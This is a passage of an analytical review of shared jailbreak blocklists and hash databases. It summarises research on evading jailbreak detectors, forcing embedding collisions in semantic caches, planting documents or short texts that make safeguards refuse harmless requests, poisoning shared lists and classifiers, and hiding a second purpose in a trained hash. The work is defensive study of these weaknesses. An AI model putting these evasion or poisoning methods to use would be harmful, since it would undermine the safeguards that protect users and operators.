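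*RePD* (2024) is unusual in considering attackers who adapt. The defence finds the known jailbreak template most similar to an incoming prompt and uses it to show the model how to separate the real request from the surrounding text. The paper acknowledges that attackers who adapt to a fixed version would still often succeed. The defence therefore replaces some words at random with similar ones, so that attackers face a slightly different version each time.

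*Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues, 2026) compared an embedding database with four other add-on defences on six small open models. With the database in place, about 25 to 30 per cent of attacks still succeeded on the larger models. A filter for suspicious words and patterns did worse, letting through up to 42 per cent on one model. The researchers had refined their 74 prompts to be harder than an earlier set, but hadn't designed them to lie far from the database's entries, as they warn attackers could. They don't give success rates for these prompts without any defence, so it is hard to tell how many attacks the database stopped.

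### Checking what a prompt does

In the comparison by Jaiswal and colleagues, the most effective defence had a second model read the answer before the user saw it. It reduced successful attacks to zero on two models and to about 9.5 per cent on another. The second stage of the memory detector also examines an answer. Both come closer than any fingerprint to testing whether two prompts do the same thing, since a reworded jailbreak is useful only if it produces a harmful answer. But they take extra time and computing power for every prompt, and they don't need a shared list.

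It may be possible to fingerprint a prompt by its effect on a chatbot's answers. *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?* (2026) tried to detect stolen system prompts, a company's standing instructions to its chatbot, by comparing chatbots' answers to 50 questions. Even after a language model had completely rewritten the instructions, the method could usually tell copies from unrelated prompts, scoring at least 0.889 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. But when the researchers added an instruction meant to disguise the copy, the score on one set of questions fell from 0.978 to 0.547. The study did not cover jailbreaks, and using dozens of questions to test every incoming prompt would be far too slow. An operator might still use such a method to decide whether two submissions to a shared database are versions of the same attack.

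Detectors that use trained models instead of lists are also sensitive to wording. In *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests* (2026), Punjabi examined five current detectors, including OpenAI's moderation tool and Meta's Llama Guard 4. At their default settings, they rejected 5–92 per cent of paraphrases of harmless prompts. When Punjabi adjusted the thresholds to reduce these false alarms, the detectors' catch rates on JailbreakBench fell from 36–100 per cent to 10–42 per cent. The embedding list of Alanova and colleagues caught 23 per cent of JailbreakBench in English. That is within the adjusted detectors' range, although the comparison is rough because the two studies set their thresholds on different prompts.

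### Harmful answers and generated images

A shared database could also contain fingerprints of model outputs, such as instructions for making a weapon. This would achieve little for text, because models usually generate it partly at random. The same request therefore yields a different text each time, and a listed answer may never appear again unless someone copies it. A company that wants to stop its model from giving the same dangerous advice twice would have to recognise the advice in new words, which is the same problem as recognising a reworded jailbreak.

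Developers could store every answer instead of only the harmful ones. *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (2023) proposed this as a way to recognise machine-written text, for example in student essays. The developer searches the stored answers for passages with a similar meaning, which can reveal a copy even after someone has paraphrased it. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey, reports that five rounds of paraphrasing cut the accuracy of this search by 75 per cent. It adds that the paraphrased texts may no longer have meant the same thing, in which case the search was right not to match them. The survey also raises privacy concerns about storing so much of what a model writes for its users.

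Judging each answer afresh doesn't remove the problem of wording either. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) found that guard models, which check other models' answers for harm, can change their verdict when someone rephrases an answer without changing its meaning.

Generated images are easier to list. Once someone saves and shares a generated picture, PhotoDNA or PDQ can match later copies as well as they match copies of a photograph. They usually won't match the next picture a model makes from the same prompt. An image list can therefore slow the spread of a particular generated picture but can't stop people from generating new ones.

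## Can a harmless prompt be made to match a listed one?

If a list compares embeddings, an attacker can probably make a harmless prompt match it. The best evidence comes from attacks on semantic caches. AI services use these caches to save money by reusing a stored answer, instead of running the model again, when a new prompt's embedding is close enough to an old one. In *From Similarity to Vulnerability*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) got such caches to return an attacker's stored answer to more than 80 per cent of the harmless questions they tried. A blocklist of embeddings would use the same matching rule, but a match would lead to a refusal or a flag instead of an answer.

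### Why a fingerprint that tolerates rewording invites collisions

Cryptographic hashes resist collisions partly because of the avalanche effect. In its strict form, flipping any single input bit flips each output bit with probability one half. Changing one letter of a prompt therefore changes about 128 bits of its 256-bit hash, about as many as differ between the hashes of two unrelated texts.

This makes such a hash useless for finding reworded prompts, because a threshold loose enough to accept the rewording would also accept about half of all unrelated texts. A fingerprint that tolerates rewording needs the opposite property, which Zhang and colleagues call locality, meaning that similar prompts get similar fingerprints. They therefore describe an embedding as a fuzzy hash, and argue that making a cache match more prompts also makes it less resistant to collisions.

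Locality lets an attacker learn from failed attempts, as it does with images. It doesn't prove by itself that unrelated prompts will match, since an ideal measure of meaning would place rewordings close together and keep everything else apart.

Real embeddings also lose information. In *Similarity Is Not Validity*, a follow-up from the same group, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) point out that an embedding converts a prompt of any length into a list of numbers of fixed length. An extra condition in a question can completely change the right answer while barely changing the embedding. If a wrong match then scores higher than a right one, no threshold can accept only the right one. A better method of comparing the two embeddings can't recover information that neither contains.

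Wrong matches can be common even without an attacker. When the follow-up team replayed about 64,000 prompts from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots, 84.2 per cent of the matches at a threshold of 0.90 were between prompts that needed different answers. *GPT Semantic Cache* (2024) reports that more than 97 per cent of matches were correct in its own tests, at a looser threshold of 0.8. The two studies used different prompts, and scores from different embedding models aren't directly comparable, so a threshold that works in one system may fail badly in another.

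The 84.2 per cent figure does not predict results for a blocklist, because two prompts that need different answers can still be versions of the same jailbreak. For example, they may wrap the same text around different forbidden questions.

### A lower bound on false matches

Zhang and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the share of matches that are false. Let h be the share of all prompts that match a stored entry, and g the share for which that entry really is right. Correct matches can make up at most g of all prompts, so false matches must make up at least h − g. Dividing by h gives

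share of matches that are false ≥ 1 − g/h.

If an entry matches 2 per cent of prompts but should match only 1 per cent, at least half of its matches are false.

The same arithmetic applies to a whole blocklist if g is the share of prompts that are jailbreaks. In the previous section's example, an embedding database flagged about 31,900 of a million prompts, a thousand of which were jailbreaks. So g is 0.1 per cent and h is 3.19 per cent, which means at least 96.9 per cent of the flags must be false. The actual figure was about 97.2 per cent, close to the bound because the database caught most of the jailbreaks.

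The bound proves less than its role in the argument suggests. If h is no larger than g, the bound is zero or negative and rules nothing out. It also holds for any matching rule, including an exact hash or a human judge, because it only counts matches. An operator can use it to show that a threshold is too loose for the traffic, but not to tell how easily an attacker could cause a particular match. The experiments are better evidence of that.

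### Attacks on 50 harmless questions

Zhang and colleagues took 50 harmless questions from a public collection of search-engine queries. For each one, a simulated attacker sent the service a malicious prompt written to match the question in the service's cache, and the service cached its answer. The researchers then asked the harmless question and checked whether the cache returned the answer to the malicious prompt. The attacker could send prompts and see the replies, but didn't know the service's embedding model or match threshold.

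The attack has two versions. The stronger one needs many trials against the target service, so it is slow and easy to notice. The stealthier one contacts the service much less.

| Cache | Questions that matched, stronger attack | Questions that matched, stealthier attack |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory cache, threshold 0.8 | 86.9% | 83.1% |
| Amazon's Bedrock | 80.6% | 78.2% |
| Microsoft's Azure | 88.3% | 86.7% |

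With only 50 questions, differences of a few points mean little. But a simpler comparison attack had a success rate of 36.2 per cent in the laboratory and at most 15.2 per cent on the commercial services, so the method clearly mattered. Without an attack, none of the questions matched a malicious entry. Raising the laboratory threshold from 0.75 to 0.90 reduced the attack's success only gradually.

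The researchers also tested whether a collision made with one embedding model works on another. When the attacker used the same model as the cache, 92 to 94 per cent of questions matched. With a different model, 49.8 to 86.9 per cent did, and similar models gave the best results. The laboratory test in the table used the pair of models with the highest rate, so an attacker who guesses badly should expect considerably worse results.

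A shared blocklist would make the embedding model easier to guess, because the companies sharing it would probably all use the same one. An attacker who knew the model could make collisions for it, and each collision would work at every company that used the same threshold.

### From a cache to a blocklist

In these experiments, the attacker writes the stored entry and the victim asks an ordinary question. The equivalent attack on a blocklist is to get a jailbreak onto the list that is written so that other people's harmless prompts match it. The attacker could submit the jailbreak, or send it to a service whose defences add flagged prompts automatically, as in the Microsoft design by Gill and colleagues.

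Attacking a blocklist this way may be easier than attacking a cache. To poison a cached answer, an attacker has to make the model produce something harmful, and the model sometimes refuses. In the laboratory test, 86.9 per cent of questions matched under the stronger attack, and 81.1 per cent received a malicious answer. A blocklist entry may only have to look like a jailbreak to the person or system that decides what to list. A contributor who tests every prompt on a real model before listing it would remove that advantage.

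The harm would be different too. In one demonstration, a cached answer made a financial agent place an order to sell shares when its user had only asked about market news. A false match on a blocklist can only cause a wrongful refusal or a mark against the user's account, which is usually less serious for one person but could happen at every member company. An attacker could also target a particular group, such as a competitor's customers or supporters of a political cause, by choosing a question that group tends to ask.

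None of these experiments tested an attack on a shared jailbreak database, so their success rates can't be used to estimate how often one would succeed. But they show that the matching rule is weak when strangers can add entries.

### Salts, stricter thresholds and separate caches

Zhang and colleagues tested a secret salt, a short random text that the cache adds to every prompt before computing its embedding. An attacker who doesn't know the salt can't compute exactly the same fingerprints. The salt reduced the share of questions that matched by 9.5 to 21 percentage points, depending on where the cache put it, but more than 60 per cent still matched. A salt adds almost no overhead to a cache that one company runs, but in a shared database, every member would need it to fingerprint its own users' prompts, and a leak by any member would expose it. The operator would then have to choose a new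 salt and recompute every entry from the original prompt.

Giving each user a separate cache completely stops these attacks between users, because an attacker's entry can only match the attacker's own prompts. It also requires storing the same answers many times and running the model more often. Separating a shared blocklist in this way would defeat its purpose, which is to let one company's discovery protect another's users.

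*Similarity Is Not Validity* compares more defences and adds two kinds of malicious entry written in fluent language. The researchers tuned each defence to reject about 5 per cent of valid matches.

| Defence | Original collisions stopped | Fluent entries stopped, longer than usual | Fluent entries stopped, normal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter threshold | 95.5% | 37.2% | 24.0% |
| Secret salt | 100% | 61.4% | 37.5% |
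| Agreement between three embedding models | 98.6% | 36.1% | 31.3% |
| Screening for unnatural text | 42.5% | 2.4% | 4.6% |
| Language model that judges each match | 100% | 69.5% | 72.3% |
| The researchers' new method | 98.2% | 95.6% | 82.0% |

Salting looks far better here than in the first study, mostly because of the tuning. A stricter threshold alone stopped 95.5 per cent of the original collisions, so most of them must have been less similar to the target question than ordinary paraphrases were. An operator could use a stricter threshold too, but it would probably miss more valid matches for jailbreaks, because versions of a jailbreak can differ much more than the paraphrases of short questions used in this test.

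Fluent entries are harder to stop because they contain a rewording of the target question along with something extra. The language model was the best of the existing defences, but it took 4.4 seconds per match. This delay would be less of a problem in a blocklist, which should match only rarely, than in a cache, which is supposed to save time on every match.

The new method exploits the extra text by deleting parts of the stored prompt and measuring whether the remainder is more similar to the incoming question than the whole was. If so, it checks whether the deleted part influenced the stored answer, and rejects the match if it did. This adds only about 0.02 milliseconds per match because the cache computes the shortened versions' embeddings in advance. Among attackers who adapted to the method, the most effective knew the victim's exact question and succeeded 8.7 per cent of the time, down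 from 58.7 per cent without the defence.

This method would be hard to transfer to a blocklist, which has no stored answers and so would lose the second check. Without that check, the method rejected between 48 and 94 per cent of valid matches when the stored question came with a harmless instruction, such as a request to be brief. The method might also help people evade the list. Someone who shortens a listed jailbreak produces a prompt that resembles part of the entry more than the whole, and the method would treat that as a sign of a false match.

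### Could one entry match thousands of prompts?

Researchers had found semantic collisions, unrelated texts that a model rates as similar, before anyone attacked a semantic cache. Song, Rush and Shmatikov introduced the term in *Adversarial Semantic Collisions* (2020). With full access to the models, they produced texts that one model classified as paraphrases of unrelated questions with 97 per cent confidence on average. They also moved irrelevant documents in a search ranking from around 1,000th place to around tenth.

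Each of those collisions had one target. *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2024) measured how many queries a few planted passages could match across nine embedding models used for search, again with full access to each model. When the attacker knew the exact query, the planted passage consistently came first. When the attacker knew only the topic, ten planted passages among 8.8 million reached the top ten results for most unseen queries on that topic with six of the nine models. Covering unrelated topics was much harder, and even 100 passages reached the top ten for only 5 to 20 per cent of general queries with most models.

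A search engine always returns its best results, however poor they are, while a blocklist flags a prompt only if its similarity to a listed entry passes a threshold. A planted passage can therefore reach the top ten without being close enough to count as a match. These findings probably overstate what one bad entry could do to a blocklist, but they suggest that flagging many prompts on one topic is a more realistic aim for an attacker than flagging everything.

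Some of the nine models were much easier to attack than others. With Contriever, a single passage reached the top ten for every query on the chosen topic. Researchers had often tested such attacks on Contriever, which made embedding search as a whole look weaker than it is. Models that compare embeddings by cosine similarity were generally harder to attack than those that use the dot product, which also depends on how large the numbers in each embedding are.

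Images allow much broader attacks. In *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024) altered an image so that it ranked first for more than 21,000 of 25,000 text searches. The unaltered image that ranked first most often did so for 102. This result doesn't carry over to a list of prompts, because an attacker can change a pixel's brightness very slightly but has to change text a whole word or character at a time. A service that compares uploaded images by embedding would be at greater risk.

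An entry that matches far too many prompts at least stands out. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (2026) presents a tool that looks for such items. The tool can also compare a search by meaning with a search by words, because an item written to dominate one often doesn't dominate the other. A blocklist operator could treat an entry as suspect if it matches many prompts by meaning but shares hardly any words with them, although a jailbreak that many people had paraphrased would look similar.

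### Making safeguards refuse harmless requests

An attacker can also add text to the victim's prompt without changing the list. Nobody seems to have tried this on a shared list, but researchers have done it to safety classifiers, which judge a prompt without looking it up. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, added short texts to harmless requests to make safeguards reject them. Texts of about 30 characters made Llama Guard 3, a classifier from Meta, flag more than 97 per cent of the requests. The attacker needed full access to the classifier, which anyone can download, and a way to change what the victim sends. An attacker could do this by corrupting a prompt template, since many people use templates that someone else wrote.

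The attack was much weaker against GPT-4o, whose inner workings the attacker couldn't see. It caused refusals for less than 16 per cent of requests, and texts made for Llama Guard 3 worked on GPT-4o only 0.7 per cent of the time. The defences the researchers tried made the attack less successful, but also left the safeguards catching less than 30 per cent of harmful prompts and flagging more than 10 per cent of harmless ones.

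The simplest version of this attack on a blocklist needs no optimisation. An attacker could hide a well-known jailbreak in a template or document, and any list that searches for entries inside longer texts could then flag innocent people who use it. The match would be correct, since the prompt contains the jailbreak, so stricter thresholds wouldn't help.

Planted documents can cause refusals in a similar way. Many chatbots look up documents and give them to the model along with the user's question. In *Hoist with His Own Petard*, Suo, Shang and colleagues (2025) planted text among these documents that triggered the model's safeguards, so it refused a harmless question. This worked more than 60 per cent of the time in many of their tests, and one planted text could block several questions.

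In *Machine Against the RAG*, Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) used a single planted document to stop a system from answering one chosen question. Some of the refusals cited safety, and others a lack of information. Across six open models and two collections of questions, the attack blocked between 28 and 73 per cent of the questions the system had previously answered. Documents made for one model rarely worked on another. Models with higher safety scores tended to be more vulnerable, probably because they refused more readily.

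All these tests used models from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at ignoring planted text. In the attack by Shafran and colleagues, the system retrieved their documents only for the intended question, so an operator who watched only the overall refusal rate would see almost no change.

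## What happens when a contributor submits false or mistaken entries?

When a contributor submits a wrong entry, every member that acts on the shared list without checking it repeats the error. Content-sharing consortia have had disputed entries and may well have had many wrong ones, but there appears to be no public case of someone deliberately poisoning a shared hash database. Security companies have exchanged signatures for longer, and some say unknown parties tried to mislead them.

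### Mistakes, disagreements and sabotage

An honest mistake is an entry that breaks the contributor's own rules for what to list. For example, a moderator might mistake a news photograph for propaganda or click the wrong label. The contributor would withdraw the entry if it knew, so the difficulty is detecting the mistake.

Members can disagree about an entry because it is right for the contributor but wrong for someone else. Posting a clip that praises an armed group can be a crime in one country and lawful political speech in another. Deleting the entry would hurt the members that need it, so the usual remedy is to label it accurately and let each member decide how to treat it. Prompt lists would probably cause many such disagreements because AI companies have different rules. If one service bans sexual fiction and another allows it, a prompt that counts as a jailbreak on the first may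 be an ordinary request on the second.

Sabotage differs from both because the contributor knows the entry is false. The label will be false too, and the contributor won't withdraw the entry when someone complains. A list's past error rate is a poor guide to sabotage, since a saboteur chooses entries for the damage they do.

The user whose post disappears usually can't tell which of these has happened, or even that a shared list was involved.

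### One entry, many removals

Suppose a faulty entry matches c harmless uploads a month at each of M companies. If the companies remove a share a of the matches without anyone looking, and the entry stays on the list for t months, the number of wrong automatic removals is

M × c × a × t.

If a mistaken entry matches 50 uploads a month at each of 20 companies, the companies automatically remove half of the matches, and nobody withdraws the entry for six months, they will wrongly remove 3,000 uploads. A single company that made the same mistake without sharing the entry would wrongly remove 150.

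The value of c varies widely. A wrongly listed holiday snap may never turn up again, but a saboteur would choose a news photograph, which could turn up thousands of times a day.

A mistaken entry can last a long time even in a list run by one company. In 2022 the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, reported that Meta had wrongly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia to a list used for automatic matching. Of the 215 people who appealed against the removal of their posts, 98 per cent won. But each successful appeal restored a post without correcting the entry, so the cartoon stayed on the list until the Board took up the case.

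Sharing can also make a mistake look better supported than it is. If a second company finds a slightly different copy of a wrongly listed picture and adds the copy's fingerprint, the list contains entries from two companies, although only one of them may have judged the picture.

### The disputes over GIFCT's database

GIFCT's first transparency report, in 2019, broke down its database of just over 200,000 fingerprints by type of content. Just Security's *Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism’s ‘Transparency Report’ Raises More Questions* pointed out that 85.5 per cent of the content (about 171,000 fingerprints) was labelled "glorification of terrorist acts", which covers anything that praises, condones or celebrates an attack afterwards. Only 0.4 per cent (roughly 800) was labelled as an imminent and credible threat. Glorification still made up three quarters of the labelled fingerprints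 at the end of 2024.

These shares show how much of the list depends on judgement. They don't measure errors, since a video labelled as glorification may be plain propaganda that nearly everyone would remove. But companies have made questionable judgements of this kind. In 2016 Facebook deleted posts by journalists and academics about the Indian army's killing of a Kashmiri separatist, on the grounds that the posts praised or supported terrorism. If a company fingerprinted pictures from such posts for a shared list, other members could remove them too.

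Just Security also expected mistaken removals to affect mostly Muslim and Middle Eastern users, because several of the United Nations sanctions lists that GIFCT relied on specifically target al-Qaeda, the Taliban and Islamic State. Those affected would include Arabic-language broadcasters who report on these groups.

Human rights groups worry most about losing evidence. Footage of an execution can be propaganda when the killers post it and evidence when an investigator does, but both copies have the same fingerprint. The Syrian Archive, which preserves records of abuses in the Syrian war, reported that YouTube's automated tools had removed more than 100,000 of its videos. Nobody has publicly traced these removals to GIFCT's list, and YouTube also uses other automated tools, so it is unclear how much the shared list contributed. This would be hard to measure, because outsiders cannot count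 videos that a company blocks during upload.

Critics also complain that outsiders can't inspect the list. In 2019, outsiders did not know what it contained, how often members wrongly removed something because of it, or how many users appealed. Just Security called for an ongoing independent audit of error rates and for approved researchers to see the listed content. Because GIFCT doesn't hold the pictures, an auditor would have to get them from the contributors, some of whom no longer have them.

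GIFCT has answered some of this criticism. When its founding companies published the 2019 report, they said they had heard the calls for transparency "loud and clear". GIFCT later became an independent organisation, though its industry members govern it, and it now publishes yearly figures by type of content and by attack. Members give feedback on too few of each other's entries for anyone to calculate an error rate.

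GIFCT's best safeguard against false entries is that each member decides for itself what to do about a match. This helps when a person reviews the match, but much less when removal is automatic, and in 2019 members did not have to disclose which they did. After the Christchurch attack, YouTube suspended human review to remove copies of the video faster, and its chief product officer acknowledged that legitimate material was also deleted. Members may therefore suspend human review in an emergency, when new entries arrive fastest and contributors have the least time to check them.

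### Has anyone deliberately poisoned a shared hash list?

The closest thing to a public case is a failed lawsuit. In February 2022, three adult performers sued Meta and the companies behind OnlyFans, a subscription site known for adult content. They alleged that OnlyFans had bribed Meta employees to label performers who used competing sites as terrorists, and that Meta had added their content to GIFCT's database, which led other platforms to suppress it too. A judge let the claims against Meta proceed that November (Poritz, 2022, *Meta Fails to Shake Performers’ OnlyFans ‘Bribery’ Lawsuit*).

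The performers withdrew the bribery allegations in July 2023. According to Meta (2024), in its request for a ruling without a trial, they never produced the 200 pages of internal documents they said they had about possible abuse of the GIFCT database. A list of supposedly blacklisted accounts included Taylor Swift's and OnlyFans' own. Meta also noted that TikTok had restricted the performers' posts too, although it did not use the GIFCT database at the time. This is one party's account, but the court ruled for Meta in September 2024 because the performers had "failed to find any proof", according to *Class Action Alleges Meta, OnlyFans ‘Blacklisted’ Certain Adult Performers from Social Media*. The judge had dismissed OnlyFans' parent company from the case a year earlier, but only because his court lacked jurisdiction over it.

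Meta offered to compute fingerprints of the performers' pictures and compare them with those in the GIFCT database, which could have settled part of the dispute, but the performers never supplied any pictures. They couldn't have made the comparison themselves without access to the database.

Meta's own list of dangerous organisations and individuals was harder to check. An employee searched it and found none of the performers, but the search covered only that day's version, years after the alleged events. Meta changes the list constantly and doesn't archive old versions. The judge questioned this practice in May 2024, according to Law360's *Dangaard et al v. Instagram, LLC et al*. His final ruling again criticised the company's "questionable recordkeeping". Someone who suspects that a false entry was on a list for three months in 2018 can prove it only if the operator keeps a dated history.

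People abuse removal systems on single platforms for money. ProPublica reported on a man known as OBN who got Instagram accounts taken down. One woman said he had her account banned and then tricked her into paying him to get it back. Meta acknowledged he had some short-term success. He did not use a shared list, but a false entry in one could have taken his victims' pictures off several platforms at once.

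The lack of a confirmed case of sabotage is only moderately reassuring. GIFCT's members are known companies that have signed contracts, which probably deters most attempts. But few people can notice a false entry, and a company that found one would have little reason to announce it.

### The antivirus companies that copied each other

Antivirus companies exchange information about malicious files partly through VirusTotal, which collects many scanners' verdicts on suspicious files and shares the data with them. KrebsOnSecurity (2015) describes an experiment that the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky Lab publicised in 2010. A German computer magazine made ten harmless files and told VirusTotal that Kaspersky's software detected them as malicious. Within a week and a half, as many as 14 security companies had declared the files dangerous.

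Dr.Web, a Russian competitor, ran a similar test but never flagged the files itself. It sent slightly modified clean files to a testing laboratory and told the laboratory that they were harmless. Seven antivirus products flagged them anyway, and a week later half the products did. The products that joined later may have copied the earlier ones or made the same mistake independently, but Dr.Web's chief executive, Boris Sharov, thought that many companies were following the leaders.

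In August 2015 Reuters reported a much more serious allegation from two former Kaspersky employees, who said the company had secretly tried for over a decade to make competitors' products treat harmless files as malicious. According to the Reuters story in iTnews' *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*, the targets included Microsoft, AVG and Avast, and some of their products deleted or disabled important files on customers' computers. The former employees said Eugene Kaspersky, the company's co-founder, had ordered some of the attacks, partly to punish smaller competitors he believed were copying his software.

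Kaspersky Lab said it had never run such a campaign and called the accusations "meritless and simply false", as TechCentral.ie's *Kaspersky denies faking anti-virus info to thwart rivals* (2015) reported. Eugene Kaspersky said his company had itself been a victim of such attacks. Sharov, who had no obvious reason to protect a competitor, also doubted that Kaspersky had deliberately attacked anyone.

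The allegation against Kaspersky remains unproven, but there is better evidence that somebody was trying to make antivirus products flag harmless files. Executives at Microsoft, AVG and Avast had previously told Reuters that unknown parties had tried this with their products. They would not comment on whether Kaspersky was responsible.

Sharov advised every company to analyse every file itself. Readers who commented on the KrebsOnSecurity article objected that this would defeat the purpose of sharing. One argued that no company could analyse the more than 100,000 new samples that arrived each day, so companies had to accept each other's results or let more malicious software through. A shared list saves work only to the extent that members trust each other's entries, but a saboteur can exploit that trust. A compromise that takes less work, and that Sharov says good companies already use,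 is to test new detections against a large collection of files known to be harmless. This catches false entries for common files, where they would do the most damage, but no company can collect every harmless file.

### Programs that write their own signatures

An attacker may not need to be a contributor if a program creates the entries. In the mid-2000s, researchers built systems that collected suspicious network traffic and automatically wrote signatures for worms, which are malicious programs that copy themselves between computers. These systems were meant to respond faster than a human analyst could.

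Chung and Mok (2006), in *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*, soon showed that an attacker could make these systems produce signatures that matched ordinary traffic, so that the defence blocked legitimate users.

An attacker can also stop a system from producing useful signatures. Polygraph, a signature generator, could reportedly cope when up to 80 per cent of the traffic it learned from was harmless traffic included by accident. Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues (2006), in *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection*, found that 50 per cent was enough to defeat it when an attacker designed the misleading traffic. A system may therefore tolerate far less sabotage than accidental error.

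In *Paragraph* (2006), Newsome, Karp and Song showed that an attacker can mislead a learning system even when every example is correctly labeled. Their simulated attacker supplied real malicious samples but chose the contents so that the system learned the wrong features. Checking whether each sample was malicious would not have stopped this attack.

These attackers only had to send traffic that the defence would collect, just as a user of the Microsoft design by Gill and colleagues only has to send prompts that get flagged. That design is less exposed in one respect, because it computes each fingerprint from a single prompt rather than from what many prompts have in common.

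### How accurate are threat-intelligence feeds?

Companies buy or exchange threat-intelligence feeds, which are lists of internet addresses, file hashes and other signs of an attack. *Reading the Tea Leaves*, by Li, Dunn and colleagues, examined 47 feeds of internet addresses and eight of file hashes, using data from December 2017 to July 2018. The feeds have changed since then, but the study is still useful because very few people have measured errors across so many shared lists.

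Nobody knows the true status of every entry, so the researchers looked for entries that were almost certainly wrong. If A is the set of entries in a feed and B is a set of items that should never be there, then

accuracy ≤ 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A|,

where |A ∩ B| is the number of entries that appear in both sets. This gives an upper limit, because a feed can contain many other errors that nobody has found.

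Li and colleagues checked 47 feeds of internet addresses for entries that were unreachable when added and entries that belonged to popular websites. They found at least one unreachable address in 33 feeds, and in 13 feeds such addresses made up more than 1 per cent of entries. Some feeds may include unreachable addresses on purpose, which probably explains why they made up 78.7 per cent of one spam feed. But 12 feeds contained addresses reserved for uses such as private networks, which should never appear on the public internet and which a basic automatic check would have removed.

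Addresses of popular websites, including GitHub, Dropbox and Bing, appeared in 21 feeds. The feed that listed GitHub had only 865 addresses, but a company that automatically blocked all of them would have cut its programmers off from a site that many of them use every day. The share of wrong entries is therefore a poor measure of the harm, which also depends on how many people use what each entry blocks.

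The file-hash feeds looked much better. Less than 1 per cent of the entries in each were known legitimate software, though these included Microsoft Office programs and the Windows calculator. In the largest feed, from Facebook's threat-data exchange, about 0.11 per cent of the 944,257 hashes were legitimate software, or roughly a thousand files.

It is harder to tell whether the rest of that feed contained errors. In a sample of 80,000 of its hashes, about half belonged to files that VirusTotal had on record but none of its scanners flagged as malicious. These entries could be mistakes or, as Li and colleagues suggest, threats aimed specifically at Facebook users, such as malicious browser extensions. An outsider can't easily tell a contributor's errors from its specialist knowledge, and the same problem would arise with jailbreaks that work on only one company's model.

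Requiring a second contributor to confirm each entry might catch errors, but it would have removed nearly everything from these feeds. For four of the six types of internet address, more than 97 per cent of the entries appeared in only one feed, and most of the hash feeds overlapped just as little. The hash feeds also never removed entries, because a malicious file doesn't become harmless, but this means that mistaken entries stay on the list too.

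### What the 97 per cent measures

Some companies also collect threat reports automatically from social media, forums and blogs. Shafee, Bessani and Ferreira (2025), in *False Alarms, Real Damage*, tested whether fake text could get into such a system. Its first filter was a classifier trained to recognise tweets about computer security. The simulated attacker could submit text and see the classifier's labels, but didn't know how the classifier worked. A commercial chatbot wrote the fakes, which had the vocabulary and layout of security warnings but weren't about security.

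The classifier wrongly accepted 97 per cent of the deliberately deceptive texts, which is the study's headline false positive rate. This rate does not measure how often the classifier is wrong about ordinary tweets. In another of the study's tests, about 94 per cent of the tweets the classifier accepted concerned security.

The fakes had also gone through two rounds of selection. The researchers improved their instructions to the chatbot by testing the results on the classifier, which had accepted 87 per cent of the earlier fakes. Three security professionals then discarded 1,340 of the 11,074 texts because they didn't look enough like security content. The classifier accepted 9,402 of the remaining 9,734.

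General-purpose chatbots did somewhat better as filters. GPT-4o accepted 75 per cent of the fakes and GPT-5-mini 68 per cent. Both models are old, and newer ones may do better. But a filter given only the text can't check whether a reported weakness exists, however large the model.

Shafee and colleagues told the professionals in advance that the texts were fake and asked only whether they looked realistic, so that nobody would look up the facts. Their answers therefore don't prove that the fakes would fool human reviewers. An analyst who checked the claims might have rejected most of them.

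The researchers also tried to flood the system with true reports. They had a language model write ten paraphrases of each real warning, and the classifier accepted 88 per cent of the 110,740 paraphrases. These could waste analysts' time even if they were all true. A shared jailbreak database would have the same weakness if anyone could submit entries, because reviewers would have to work through many versions of jailbreaks they already had.

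Fake entries can do lasting damage if the system is trained on the entries it accepts. When the researchers added all 9,402 accepted fakes to the classifier's training data, its F1 score fell from 0.93 to 0.57, though the score stayed above 0.90 through the first 4,500.

Confirmed poisoning of threat-intelligence platforms rarely becomes public, according to Shafee and colleagues, but false reports do get into them. Criminals on web forums have repeatedly claimed to have stolen data that turned out to be invented or recycled from old leaks. News sites and threat feeds sometimes repeat these claims before anyone checks them, and defenders then waste time on attacks that never happened.

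### Who supplies the fingerprint function?

Even if every contributor is honest, members have to trust whoever supplies the function that computes the fingerprints. In *Deep Perceptual Hashing Algorithms with Hidden Dual Purpose* (2023), Jain and colleagues trained an image hash to also recognise one chosen person's face in new photographs. It identified that person 67 per cent of the time, and still found copies of known images as well as a normal hash of its type did.

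The supplier could activate the hash's hidden second purpose by adding to the database a single image that looked as if it belonged there. Neither testing the hash on its official task nor inspecting that image would have revealed this purpose.

This hash, like NeuralHash, was a trained neural network. Hiding a purpose in PDQ would be much harder because anyone can read its published steps. A prompt database that matched by meaning would have to use a trained model, so its members would need to trust the model's supplier as well as each other.

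## Is a classifier trained on shared jailbreaks safer than a list?

A classifier trained on shared jailbreaks is usually harder to evade than a list, because it can learn to recognise wordings that nobody has submitted. But a poisoned classifier can do more damage than a poisoned list and is harder to repair. In one experiment, 18 bad submissions made a classifier flag 98 per cent of harmless questions about professional law.

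The Frontier Model Forum's agreement already lets AI companies train on each other's jailbreaks. Each company can do this with its own models, so members don't have to agree on an embedding model or a match threshold.

### How Rapid Response works

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, proposed a way to do this after people had publicly broken even strong defences within hours of their release. They assume that some new jailbreaks will always work at first, and try to block similar ones quickly. The method has four steps:

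1. The company finds a few prompts that got past its safeguards, for example by checking the model's answers afterwards.
2. A language model writes many variants of each prompt, which keep its style but ask for different harmful things.
3. The company trains a detector on the originals, the variants and a large number of harmless prompts.
4. The detector checks every new prompt before it reaches the chatbot.

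The variants are needed because a classifier can't learn much from a handful of examples. When the researchers trained one on a single example of each type of attack, about 12 per cent of new attacks still succeeded. That fell to about 1.3 per cent when they also had a model try to write 1,000 variants for each type.

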